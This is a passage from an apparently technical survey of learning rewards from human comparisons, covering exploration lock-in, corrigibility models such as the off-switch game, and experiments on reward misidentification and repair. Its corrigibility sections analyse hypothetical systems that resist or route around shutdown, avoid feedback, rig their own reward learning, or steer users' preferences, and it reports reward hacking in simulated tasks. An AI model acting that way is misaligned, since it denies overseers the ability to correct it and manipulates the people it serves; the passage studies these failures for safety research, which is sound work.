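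### Priors that exclude the truth

A Bayesian learner can lock in an error before any data arrive, because a candidate that starts with zero probability can never recover.

If the true candidate starts with any probability above zero, a low starting value only delays learning. Suppose again that A is better by 1 under the true candidate and worse by 1 under the false one. Each correctly recorded label raises the log odds on the true candidate by 0.46 on average. The learner therefore needs about 30 comparisons to reach even odds if the true candidate starts at one in a million, and about 500 if it starts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

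When the prior excludes the truth, the learner converges on the remaining candidate whose predictions are closest to people's choices, as Berk's theorem implies. The result may be harmless or badly wrong. With a true gap of 1 and candidates of −1 and 3, the learner settles on 3, which exaggerates the gap but ranks the answers correctly. If the candidates are −1 and 4, it settles on −1 and prefers the worse answer, B, because the candidate of 4 predicts that B will win only 1.8% of comparisons, far below its actual share of 27%.

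Restricting the rewards that a model can represent can unintentionally give the true reward zero probability. A reward model that cannot detect factual errors gives zero probability to every reward that penalises them. Rounding can also cause the problem, because a computer that stores probabilities as ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. In the example, a surplus of 104 wrong labels would reduce the true reward's probability to zero in this way, and no number of correct labels could then raise it. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this rounding problem.

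### Training that reinforces what it tried first

A policy can keep making a mistake even when the reward model is right, because training usually changes the policy only through the answers it samples. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1, answer B has a reward of 0.5, and the policy starts by giving each half the time. A crude training program multiplies an answer's odds by e raised to its reward whenever the policy samples it. After k samples of B in a row, the chance that the next one is also B is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5k)). Multiplying these chances for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives about 0.13. So in about 13% of runs the policy never samples A, although the reward model would score it correctly.

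Ordinary policy-gradient training takes smaller steps as the policy becomes more deterministic, so this lock-in is temporary. With the same rewards and a step size of 1, the probability that the policy has not chosen A in its first k samples is roughly proportional to 1/k. The policy will eventually choose A with probability 1, but the expected number of samples before it does is infinite.

Training programs usually subtract the policy's average reward before each update, which solves the problem in this example. B scores below the average, so sampling it makes it less likely. With more answers, subtracting the average does not always work. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, a mediocre answer scored well above the average at first and crowded out the best one.

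The guarantees for greedy sampling don't cover this kind of failure, because they assume the learner computes the exact best policy for its current reward estimate in every round. In practice, training continues from an existing policy for a limited number of steps, so the result can depend on what that policy happened to sample.

Errors in the reward and the policy can also reinforce each other. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few unfavourable comparisons can lead a policy to give a type of answer less often. People then see fewer such answers, so the mistaken reward estimate may last for many rounds.

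### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to reserve some comparisons for options that currently look bad. Suppose an option that wins 60% of comparisons on average has ten more losses than wins so far, and the learner gives it 5% of all further comparisons. It needs about 50 comparisons to even its record, so recovery takes about 1,000 comparisons in total. Giving 50 comparisons to each of 1,000 unrelated options would take 50,000.

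Some regret of this kind is unavoidable when one option's reward gives no information about the others. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves lower bounds on the total regret of any learner that chooses among K such options for T rounds and observes their rewards directly. Under a strong enough penalty, the worst-case regret is at least proportional to K/β, times a logarithmic factor. Under a very weak penalty, it grows roughly as √(KT).

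Deliberate exploration directs the extra comparisons to answers that the learner knows little about. The method of Xie and colleagues adds a term to the training objective that favours policies less likely to give the answers already drawn from the starting policy. In the example with two answers, nearly all the answers drawn are B. Comparisons of B with itself fit both candidate policies equally well, so the extra term tips the choice to the policy that gives A. The learner then tries A almost at once, and a few dozen comparisons with B are enough to show which is better. If the starting policy gave A with a probability of one in a million, passive exploration would take about 500,000 rounds to produce it.

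Xie and colleagues prove that their method needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the coverability divided by the square of the accepted loss. Coverability measures how hard it is for even the best possible dataset to represent all the candidate policies at once. It is at most 2 in the example and never more than the number of possible answers. The bound on comparisons avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β but still grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Because a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, the guarantee is useful for language models only if their policies have enough structure to keep coverability low.

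A bonus meant to encourage exploration can also have no effect. Li and colleagues examine a common theoretical form that favours reward estimates under which the best policy would score highly. Under a KL penalty, a learner can increase this bonus by adding the same constant to every reward, which changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the resulting policy. Earlier methods based on this idea worked in practice because their designers had modified the formula. Li and colleagues correct the formula so that the bonus favours answers the starting policy rarely gives.

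Their language-model tests suggest that the bonus helps most when good answers are rare. They trained a model on 12,000 mathematics problems after removing those it could solve within two attempts. Without the bonus, the trained model solved 56.9% of test problems within 16 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. With the bonus, it solved 61.9% to 62.8%. On general prompts under a KL penalty, the bonus raised the win rate against the original model by only about one to three percentage points. Programs supplied the feedback in both tests.

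Zhang and colleagues base their bonus on the comparisons that people have already made. Let ψ be the difference between two answers' features. The learner adds up the outer products of the past differences in a matrix V = λI + Σψψᵀ, where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The bonus for a new pair is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

If λ is 1 and ψ has length 1, this is 1 for a kind of difference that nobody has judged and about 0.1 after 100 comparisons of that kind, so the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. Its guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. If an important feature is missing, two answers that differ only in that feature look identical to the learner, and the bonus gives it no reason to compare them.

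## Formal models of systems that ignore or influence later feedback

The remedies in the previous section assume that the system keeps responding to feedback and that people keep giving honest feedback. A capable system could ignore people's corrections or influence what they say. Formal models usually treat the system as an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Neth notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to this rule. The models therefore show what incentives a learning scheme creates, not how a particular language model will behave.

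### Why an uncertain system might accept correction

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that can act at once, propose the action and give a person the chance to switch it off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it does not know U. If the person allows the action exactly when U is not negative, then

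$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of proposing the action, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice without asking. Proposing is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant still asks, but it gains only 0.5 instead of 8.

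The argument works only if Alice's answer is good evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They show that a robot certain of U has no reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake. If the robot's estimate of U instead follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

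$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The robot has a stronger incentive to defer when it is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because it makes the robot less useful. In the researchers' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

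Neth shows that even a small chance of mistakes can remove the incentive to ask. In the example with a range of −10 to 90, suppose Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε. Asking then has an expected value of 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Even an assistant that listens to Alice may not defer to her. If ε is 2%, her refusal lowers the expected value of the booking to about 2.8, which is still positive, so an assistant that listened and then decided for itself would book anyway.

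An assistant may prefer not to receive feedback. Neth points out that an agent can rationally avoid free information if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or might update its beliefs incorrectly. Whether a system defers to people therefore depends on its prior and its decision rule. This weakens the case for the off-switch game, which was supposed to keep people safe even if designers could not specify the right reward.

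### When no candidate reward is right

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in a system based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. People know θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and advise the system which option to choose. With 10% probability, a sign error makes the system value the risky option at 2 + 52θ instead, and the system assigns zero probability to such an error.

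With the sign error, the system values the risky option at 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever people say. If θ is 1, the true reward is −50. The table shows the best results people can get.

| System's formula | θ | Chance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 |

The last case alone lowers the average by 2.5, and the average is at most −1.05. Adding a shutdown button does not help if the system decides whether to obey it.

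More evidence does not help either. The system assumes that people recommend the best option except for occasional random slips. Under its faulty formula, the risky option is best for both values of θ, so advice to take the safe option is equally improbable under both and does not change the system's estimate of θ. Even if the estimate did change, the risky option would still be best under the faulty formula. The system also cannot learn the correct formula, because it assigns that formula zero probability from the start.

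A fixed rule that makes the system obey every shutdown order would help. People could always recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the system started towards the risky one. They would get 1 in the 90% of cases where the formula is correct and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

This protection fails if the system can reach the risky option without passing through a state where the button works. The faulty system values that route more than being shut down, so it takes the route, and the average becomes negative again. Carey considers two ways to change the incentive. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a correctly programmed system shut down, which earns nothing. The second, compensating the system for exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down, works if avoiding the button has some disadvantage for the system. It fails if avoiding the button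 brings even a small benefit, such as freeing the button's hardware for another use.

To help a system detect its own errors, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that it follow instructions for a trial period and keep deferring if it cannot predict them. This should catch the sign error when θ is 1, since people would keep recommending an option that the system did not expect. But Carey describes a system whose internal model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts people's choices perfectly during the trial and then always takes the bad action. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

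### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, a system has less reason to defer as it learns more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. In the hotel example with a range of −40 to 60, if Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, asking her is worth about 17.5. If the assistant could work out the booking's exact value from her past behaviour, deciding for itself would be worth 18. An assistant that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain.

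The problem of fully updated deference is that once a system has learned everything it expects to learn about the reward, people's objections give it no further reason to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, presents the problem as a challenge from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. People's reactions could change its choice of colour but not its decision to make paperclips, because every reward it considers favours them.

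Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that the system in such examples gives the intended reward zero probability from the start. If the system gives it some probability and reasons well, it will resist shutdown only when resisting serves people better. If it resists when doing so is harmful, it has a bad prior or false beliefs, and those would endanger almost any approach to alignment. On this view, the real problem is building systems that are both capable and well calibrated.

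Critics mostly accept this reasoning but say it leaves the hardest part unsolved, which is writing a learning procedure that finds the right reward when given unlimited data. Many of them doubt that anyone can write one, and they want an off switch to protect people if the procedure fails.

The disagreement is therefore about how likely a fully updated system is to be wrong. The hotel example shows how reliable it would have to be. Suppose the assistant has finished learning and concludes that the booking is worth 20, but there is a chance q that the true value is −20. Alice still errs 2% of the time. If the assistant is right, booking without asking gains 0.4 on average by avoiding her mistakes. If it is wrong, it loses 19.6 on average. Ignoring Alice is better on average only if q is below 2%, which is Alice's own error rate.

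The assistant may be unable to apply this test correctly, because it will estimate q as zero if it has ruled out the truth. Giving the intended reward a positive starting probability does not guarantee a small q, because of the misspecification and partial identifiability described earlier. Because of these requirements, the critics have the stronger case about systems that have finished learning. Uncertainty is more useful while a system still has much to learn, and some supporters hope that research on human choice will improve quickly enough to keep the remaining errors small.

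### Making deference a separate goal

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) connects the off-switch game to learning from comparisons. In its version of the game, an assistant estimates a person's utility from a set of choices before deciding whether to defer. If the person sometimes errs, an assistant that relies on a single best estimate never has a reason to defer. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, such an assistant never deferred, while assistants that kept a range of plausible utilities sometimes did. Standard reward models give a single score for each answer, so they lack the uncertainty on which this argument depends.

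The way people give feedback can also make them look less reliable than they are. Suppose Alice cares about comfort and price but has no fixed way to trade them off. If a form forces her to choose between a comfortable hotel and a cheap one, she may choose differently each time. The assistant interprets these reversals as errors, so it has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if Alice is otherwise rational and can say that two options are incomparable, deferring is again never worse than the alternatives. They criticise preference datasets for generally not allowing this answer, although Christiano and colleagues let their judges mark a pair as impossible to compare.

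For shutdown orders, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter solution, a lexicographic ranking that compares options on obedience first and considers the tasks only if there is a tie. A bonus for obeying, by contrast, must exceed everything the system could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 outweighs one task but not two. They recommend building in the ranking instead of learning it from comparisons. If a dataset did not record when a shutdown order was in force, the learner would favour either shutting down or staying on in every situation, whichever was preferred more often in the data.

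Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The task reward has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain in the lower-priority scores can outweigh failing to wait. In a one-step off-switch game, the best policy always waits, whatever the task reward, even if that reward has a sign error.

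A sign error in the score for waiting would penalise the system for waiting for approval instead of rewarding it. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure in the one-step game is at most a constant times the combined error in the learned scores and in planning. This guarantee is useful only when the errors are small, so the system must still learn the safety scores accurately. Nayebi says that the remaining difficulty is data coverage and generalisation, which are also the weak points of ordinary reward models. Waiting for approval does not ensure good results, because people may approve something harmful. To prove that the system benefits people on average, Nayebi has to assume that they stop any action they expect to be worse than shutdown.

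### Changing the people who give feedback

A system that always obeys people can still influence what they ask for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change people's preferences. In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates a conspiracy theory at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original views.

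A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will show him conspiracy theories at every step if it plans at least three steps ahead. The first lowers the total rating by 100, but the total over ten steps is 800. Training on Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts with his original views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives feedback, the learned reward favours keeping him one. If he later stops believing the theories by chance, the system influences him to believe them again.

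Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They point out that retraining may not fix it, because Bob will sincerely express the same preference again while he is under the system's influence. The learner could keep every comparison and fit the data perfectly without correcting the error, because the policy leads Bob to give feedback that supports the error. Bob would return to his original views after a period without the system, so asking him then could provide different evidence.

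This counts as an error only if Bob's original preferences are the intended ones. Carroll and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from the ratings whether they are, because the same ratings could describe someone who dislikes an activity at first and then comes to value it for good reasons.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives allows a policy only if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. Planning fewer steps ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it does not reliably prevent harmful influence, because a system that looks only one step ahead may show users clickbait that gradually destroys their trust.

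Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for chatbots with an objective based on the judgements people make after seeing the answer. Such training can reward flattery or persuasion within an answer. But in a typical round the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so training does not directly reward the policy for changing the judgements people give in the next round. The incentive to change later judgements is stronger if training rewards long interactions with the same person, as in Bob's case.

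### Learning that a system can steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that learn a reward while pursuing it, and give conditions that prevent such a system from steering its own learning. Learning is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, so that the system's actions can reveal the reward but not change it.

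A weaker condition is that learning is unriggable, which means that the average reward function the system will learn does not depend on its policy π:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\bar R(h)\quad\text{is the same for every }\pi$$

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions that the system considers possible after that history. The same must hold from every intermediate point in a history.

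In the researchers' example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the goal. Becoming a banker would earn 10 under the banker's reward, but becoming a doctor would earn only 1 under the doctor's reward.

| Parents' answers | Type of learning | What the choice of parent affects |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same, with each career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing |
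| Independent, with each career equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | The career, if the parents disagree |
| Mother always says banker, father always says doctor | Riggable | The career, every time |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother in order to get the easier goal. The child would still ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because a final reward of 9 is better than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that learning is riggable exactly when some relabelling of the possible rewards would make the system accept a sure loss of this kind, leaving it worse off under every reward it might learn.

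Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the learning is unriggable. The system chooses to be rewarded for its opponent's win because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

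A system can also avoid feedback that it expects to lower its estimated reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid where both parents, if asked, would say "doctor". Until the system asked, it gave the two careers equal weight, so it valued going straight for the banker's money at 4.9. It learned to do this without asking either parent. Under the correct reward, it earned −0.1, but could have earned 0.9 by acting as a doctor.

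Their remedy is to base the reward on what people would have said if the system had not interfered. For example, a system whose goal is whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if the goal were instead what someone would have written had nobody switched the system on. In the grid, they defined the correct reward as the answer the mother would give under a fixed default policy, and the system earned the full 0.9.

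A system with an uninfluenceable reward can still change people. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that pursues his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, although he now rates each step at −10. The target stays fixed, but the system has changed Derek and disregards his new preferences.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers can avoid this by fixing the process in advance, but then they have to get it right the first time. If they later found a sign error like Carey's, they could not correct it without giving up the guarantee against rigging.

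## Simulated tasks in which the true reward is known

With human judges, researchers cannot check a learned reward directly against the intended one, because the intended reward is not written down. In a simulated task, the researcher writes the true reward function, generates comparisons from it and fits a reward model to them. The researcher then checks how often the model correctly predicts comparisons it was not trained on, and how well a policy trained on the learned reward scores under the true reward.

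If the policy scores badly on the true reward, the reward model may be wrong, or reinforcement learning may have failed to find a good policy for it. To tell these apart, researchers train a second policy on the true reward and score both policies with the reward model. If the first policy gets the higher score, the reward model is wrong.

These experiments leave out most of what makes human feedback difficult. The simulated judges follow the true reward, either without errors or with errors of a known kind, so misspecification arises only if the researcher builds it in. The tasks and networks are also small. A failure therefore shows that ordinary training can go wrong even under favourable conditions, but not how often it goes wrong elsewhere.

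### Accurate reward models that train bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this failure. In its Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers recorded a well-trained policy with varying amounts of random action added, then labelled every pair of recordings without error. The table gives results for 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three runs.

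| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse policy the higher score. In Feeding, it scored the worse policy at 277 and the better one at 124, although their true returns were −27 and 129.

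Tien and colleagues attribute these failures to causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on a pattern that accompanies good outcomes in the data but does not cause them. In Reacher, fast-moving joints happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the policy folded its arm and spun. In Feeding, the reward model misused a relevant feature, the spoon's signed distance x from the mouth in centimetres, which is positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward includes a penalty proportional to |x|, but the model learned something closer to a penalty proportional to x. The two agree when the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most recordings. When x is negative, the learned penalty becomes a bonus, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

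The number of comparisons overstates the coverage, because all 52,326 came from only 324 recordings, each compared with every other. Labelling the same pairs again would not have taught the reward model that putting the spoon behind the head is wrong.

Larger datasets, which also contained more recordings, helped in some tasks. Success in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. Success in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, showed the clearest correction. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the worse policy higher. With 7,140, it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326, it scored the better one clearly higher. The policy trained on that last reward still ran poorly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning.

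Results also depend on the information the reward model receives. Removing irrelevant features steadily improved results in Reacher but did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant. In another set of Feeding runs, the trained policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received information about the food, and 4.0% when it did not. In the 4.0% case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The gap between the 97.3% success rate here and 60.3% in the main runs suggests that the size of the failure depends heavily on details of the set-up.

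Noisy labels made the policies worse while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. In Reacher, the policies got worse even though judges who followed the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. The theoretical advantage of noisy choices depends on exact choice probabilities, but this dataset had only one label per pair. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

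Tien and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons in rounds. In each round they recorded ten runs of the newest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and continued training the reward model and the policy on the enlarged dataset. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had a very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. An early error seems to have survived even though the later data included the policy's own bad behaviour. The cause may have been the training procedure rather than the data, because the researchers fine-tuned the existing reward model instead of training a new one. They describe the test as preliminary, and 50 rounds are not enough to tell whether the error was locked in or the model was learning slowly.

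### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

When people compare clips from a policy as it trains, the policy's good performance does not show that the final reward model is right. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested the reward model by freezing it and using it to train a new policy from scratch. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had briefly tried this on Atari games in 2018 and found that the new training could fail.

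McKinney and colleagues trained reward models in HalfCheetah on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, made by simulated judges who followed the Bradley–Terry model. They varied how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved its true return but lowered that of the new policies.

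McKinney and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from gaps in the clips used to train the reward model. When the original policy trains for longer between rounds of comparisons, it soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running and few show the stages between flailing and running. A new policy starts by flailing, where the reward model has had little data and gives poor guidance. The original policy did not face this problem in the same way, because it learned from a series of reward models that the researchers kept updating with clips of its current behaviour. The datasets fit this explanation, since clips from the 8-million-step runs were concentrated at high rewards and those from the 1-million-step runs were more varied. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and did not test whether adding the missing clips would solve the problem.

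A second experiment shows more directly how a new policy can find a gap in the comparison data. In a grid with two rooms, the true reward favours staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and a reward network could give some squares there very high scores by accident. New policies that optimised the frozen reward sometimes went to those squares and earned almost no true reward. Others did much better than the original policies.

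Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this grid, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original one. Separate networks are unlikely to overrate the same squares, and if their errors were independent and equally large, averaging five would shrink the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so a researcher who evaluated only those would have missed the improvement.

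In a simpler grid, training the original policy for longer did not make new policies worse, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general. The result matters mainly to developers who want to reuse the reward with a stronger training algorithm or a different kind of network, since anyone who needs only the original policy can discard the reward model.

### Learners that choose their own questions

In active querying, the learner chooses which comparisons to request, and it can often manage with fewer of them as a result. A common rule is to request the comparison expected to reduce uncertainty most. The learner calculates that expectation from its own model of how people choose, so if the model is wrong, the comparisons it requests can be unrepresentative.

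Suppose a person rates items by x², where x is between 0 and 1, with some random error. The learner assumes the rating is βx and estimates β. The most informative question is always about the item with x = 1, because changing β changes the predicted rating most there. Asking only about that item leads to β = 1, whereas spreading questions evenly leads to β = 0.75. The average squared error over all items is 0.033 in the first case and 0.0125 in the second, so asking only the most informative question makes the error 2.7 times as large, even with unlimited data. If the learner had correctly assumed βx², asking only about x = 1 would have given the right answer for every item.

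This extra error is active-learning bias. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it in a simulation of choices about money. Each question offered a choice between no change and a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. In each of 1,000 runs, the learner asked 100 questions drawn from a set of 200 gambles, and the researchers then measured how well it predicted choices across the whole set.

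The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which weights the value of each result by its probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, active and random querying reached nearly the same accuracy, but active querying got there faster. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, active querying ended with worse predictions than random querying. The bias was generally larger when the learner's model was further from the truth.

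The bias was smaller when the learner assumed that people choose more randomly than they do. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues used a simpler problem, fitting a curve. They kept the questions that the learner had chosen when it assumed little noise, and changed only the noise assumed in fitting the answers. The bias fell by almost as much as when the learner also chose new questions. The benefit therefore came mostly from drawing more cautious conclusions, which also means that the learner learns less from each answer.

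Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences were unstable, noisy or more complex than the learner assumed. Their motivating example is choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Most of the simulated people scored each patient by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features. The learner asked 5 to 50 questions, and the researchers checked its predictions on 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 simulated people. They tested a Bayesian method that seeks the most informative question and a simpler method that asks about the pair it finds hardest to predict.

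| Simulated person | Active querying compared with random querying |
|---|---|
| Stable weights and no noise | More accurate |
| Keeps only the most important of 5 features after 10 questions | Bayesian method more accurate again within about 10 further questions |
| Switches to unrelated weights over 10 features after 20 or 30 questions | Similar or less accurate up to question 50 |
| Uses if–then rules, although the learner assumes a weighted sum | Bayesian method slightly more accurate with many features; both methods similar or worse with few |
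| Weighs the features consistently but makes random errors in the final choice | Bayesian method more accurate |
| Weights vary randomly from one question to the next | Similar at almost every noise level |

After preferences change, the old answers affect an active learner in two ways, because they remain in the data and influence which questions it asks next. Random questions avoid the second effect. Keswani and colleagues expect active querying to recover eventually, so the old answers should only delay learning. Sloman and colleagues found a more serious bias, which comes from a wrong model and would remain even after more questions of the same kind.

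Real people show some of this instability. In an earlier kidney study by some of the same researchers, participants answered 60 questions a day for ten days, and many changed how they weighted different features. When certain questions were repeated, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Keswani and colleagues suggest that developers who know early answers are unreliable discard them or give recent answers more weight. Sloman and colleagues recommend including some exploratory questions, which protect against an unrepresentative sample even if the developer doesn't know exactly what is wrong.

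### Repairing a faulty reward

The experiments above mostly show how errors arise. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward known to be faulty and test whether comparisons can correct it. Their method, preference-based reward repair, takes a reward that a person has written by hand and learns a correction g for each transition:

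$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward. Simulated judges compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and the program fits the correction g to all the comparisons so far. Suppose the written reward gives behaviour A a total of 3 and behaviour B 5, but judges prefer A. The correction could raise A's total or lower B's. The method favours lowering B's, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by overrating something. It also discourages changes where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Both restraints weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the assumption does not have to hold.

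The researchers used four tasks whose written rewards have known flaws. In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward favours a high average speed, so self-driving cars block a motorway entrance to keep other vehicles out. The other tasks involve lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The simulated judges compared whole sequences in most tasks, with Bradley–Terry noise.

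After two rounds, repair gave a higher true return than every alternative in three of the tasks. In the traffic task, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative in all four tasks, averaged over three runs. Repair could target a few faulty transitions, but it sometimes needed many comparisons. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task.

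The tomato task also partly replicates the results of Tien and colleagues, with a different team and setting. The true reward counts each tomato once, when the robot first waters it. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward model learned from scratch rewarded the robot every time it entered a square with a tomato. In the recordings, the robot had always watered more tomatoes when it visited more of these squares. The trained policy stayed at one tomato and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

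An alternative repair method failed in a way that resembles lock-in. The written reward in this task wrongly gives credit for visiting a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The alternative method compared only recordings of its own policy, which headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Judges preferred the runs that watered more of those three, so the method raised the rewards near them, and the next policy stayed in the same area. It never explored the top half of the grid, and performance did not improve. The method failed because the comparisons lacked the necessary information, not because of leftover network weights, since the program refitted the correction from scratch to all the comparisons in every round.

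Preference-based repair avoided this partly because the reference policy watered tomatoes elsewhere, but that alone was not enough. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the reference policy but used the ordinary logistic loss, the program raised the rewards for whatever the reference policy did, and the new policy copied it without trying the remaining tomatoes. Preference-based repair instead lowered the rewards for overrated behaviour, so untried options remained attractive.

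Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the kind of test that McKinney and colleagues recommend, training new policies on the repaired rewards. These policies performed reliably across different random starts. Longer training gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually made the insulin policy worse, so some error remained in that reward.

The researchers prove that with unlimited data and error-free judges who choose by regret, repair eventually yields a policy at least as good as the reference policy. This does not guarantee the best policy. The experiments are weaker evidence about repairing a reward learned from bad comparisons, because they concern errors in a hand-written reward, which the program can correct without having to outweigh any mistaken labels.

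### Recovery after preferences change

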